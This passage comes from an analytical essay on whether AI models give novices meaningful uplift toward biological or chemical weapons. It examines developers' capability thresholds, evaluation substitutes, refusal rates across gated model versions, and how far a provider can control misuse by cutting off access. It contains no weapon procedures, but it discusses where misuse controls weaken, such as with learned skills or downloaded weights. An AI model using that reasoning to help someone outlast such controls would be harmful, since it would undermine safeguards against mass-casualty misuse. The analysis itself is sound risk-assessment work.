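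The argument that models weaken the barrier needs four premises:

1. People with bad intentions mostly lack practical skill.
2. That lack is what stops them.
3. A model can make up for it.
4. They can get the model's help and keep it for long enough.

Evidence that a novice and a model perform as one expert would support the third premise, at least for the techniques in the trial, but it would not affect the other premises. Vogel could accept that the pair is an expert at dye dilutions and still deny that a lack of such experts is what holds weapons programmes back.

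The third premise would also hold if the pair were not an expert. Suppose an expert succeeds at a task 80% of the time, a pair 40% and a novice alone 5%. In five independent attempts, the pair has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 23% for the novice alone. The pair is much less reliable than the expert, but the model still greatly improves the novice's chance of success. Uplift is therefore a better guide to this premise than expertise.

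### Thresholds based on the person helped

Developers already assess the risk in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once someone has connected it to tools and equipment.

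OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same wording for the top two of its three tiers. The lowest tier covers models that offer little beyond public information, or only minor help to experts. One criterion for the middle tier is that a model provides information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", so the remote human expert in a five-arm trial is a natural comparison.

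Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took a similar approach in 2025. One threshold covered significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A higher one covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams.

An assessor can apply these thresholds without deciding who the expert is or whether a person and a model form one mind, by measuring what people achieve with and without the model. The thresholds also cover help to experts, which an assessor would miss by asking only whether a novice had become an expert. They also make the comparison explicit. But OpenAI's baseline is 2021, and Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet of 2025, so their estimate doesn't directly show whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold.

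OpenAI's novice also differs from the student. The company means "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which could include a biology graduate who has used a pipette for years. Complete beginners in a trial might fail even with the model's help, while people with a little training might succeed with it.

Developers often publish evidence that is further removed from laboratory work than their risk thresholds are. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology, on 30 October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists evaluations of protocol questions, troubleshooting and biological predictions. The company classified the model as High, one level below Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that these tests measure specific capabilities and don't fully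 examine the ability to cause harm.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes three newer evaluations. In the first, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. This is a good test of judgement because the model can't have read the answers. The second tests whether the model can invent methods in computational biology, and the third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out alone, using benign organisms. These evaluations are more relevant to helping experts or working without people than to guiding a novice's hands-on work.

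There are good reasons to use such substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that researchers often can't test the dangerous tasks themselves and that key evidence is confidential. OpenAI says it treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because people keep finding better ways to use models. Camera glasses could be one of those ways, so a score on written questions may understate what the same model can do at a bench.

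Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The October release still used the High and Critical levels.

### Dependence on access

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI supplies it only to organisations it has approved. Infobae reports that, on one set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Two students could therefore be working with the same underlying competence but getting different amounts of help, depending on which version they can use.

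To estimate the ability hidden by refusals, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of High capability. This score better reflects the model's competence, while the ordinary score is closer to what a user receives.

OpenAI also requires customers to have qualified people review the model's results before using them to guide experiments. A beginner following the model's spoken instructions would meet this requirement only if an expert checked them first. The arrangement OpenAI permits therefore already includes a human expert alongside the model and the user.

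The assistance-based thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* don't distinguish a novice who needs the model every day from one who has learned from it. OpenAI's description of the biological category includes both laboratory assistance and skill-building. But only the second novice keeps the skill when access ends, as in outcomes B and C of the invented trial.

This affects how far a provider can rely on being able to cut people off. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models that run on a provider's servers, because the provider can withdraw them after clear misuse and will probably see small cases before large ones. This argument is reasonable for novices who need constant prompting from the model. It is weaker for a novice who has already learned the technique, and it doesn't apply if she has downloaded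 the model's weights.

Continued access to the model matters most in long projects, where a novice who loses it halfway may be unable to interpret the records and unfinished work. Evaluators could measure this dependence by giving novices harmless tasks and removing the model after a day, a week and two months. If most novices could work alone after a week, a provider that took a month to notice misuse would cut off access too late to keep most of them from continuing.
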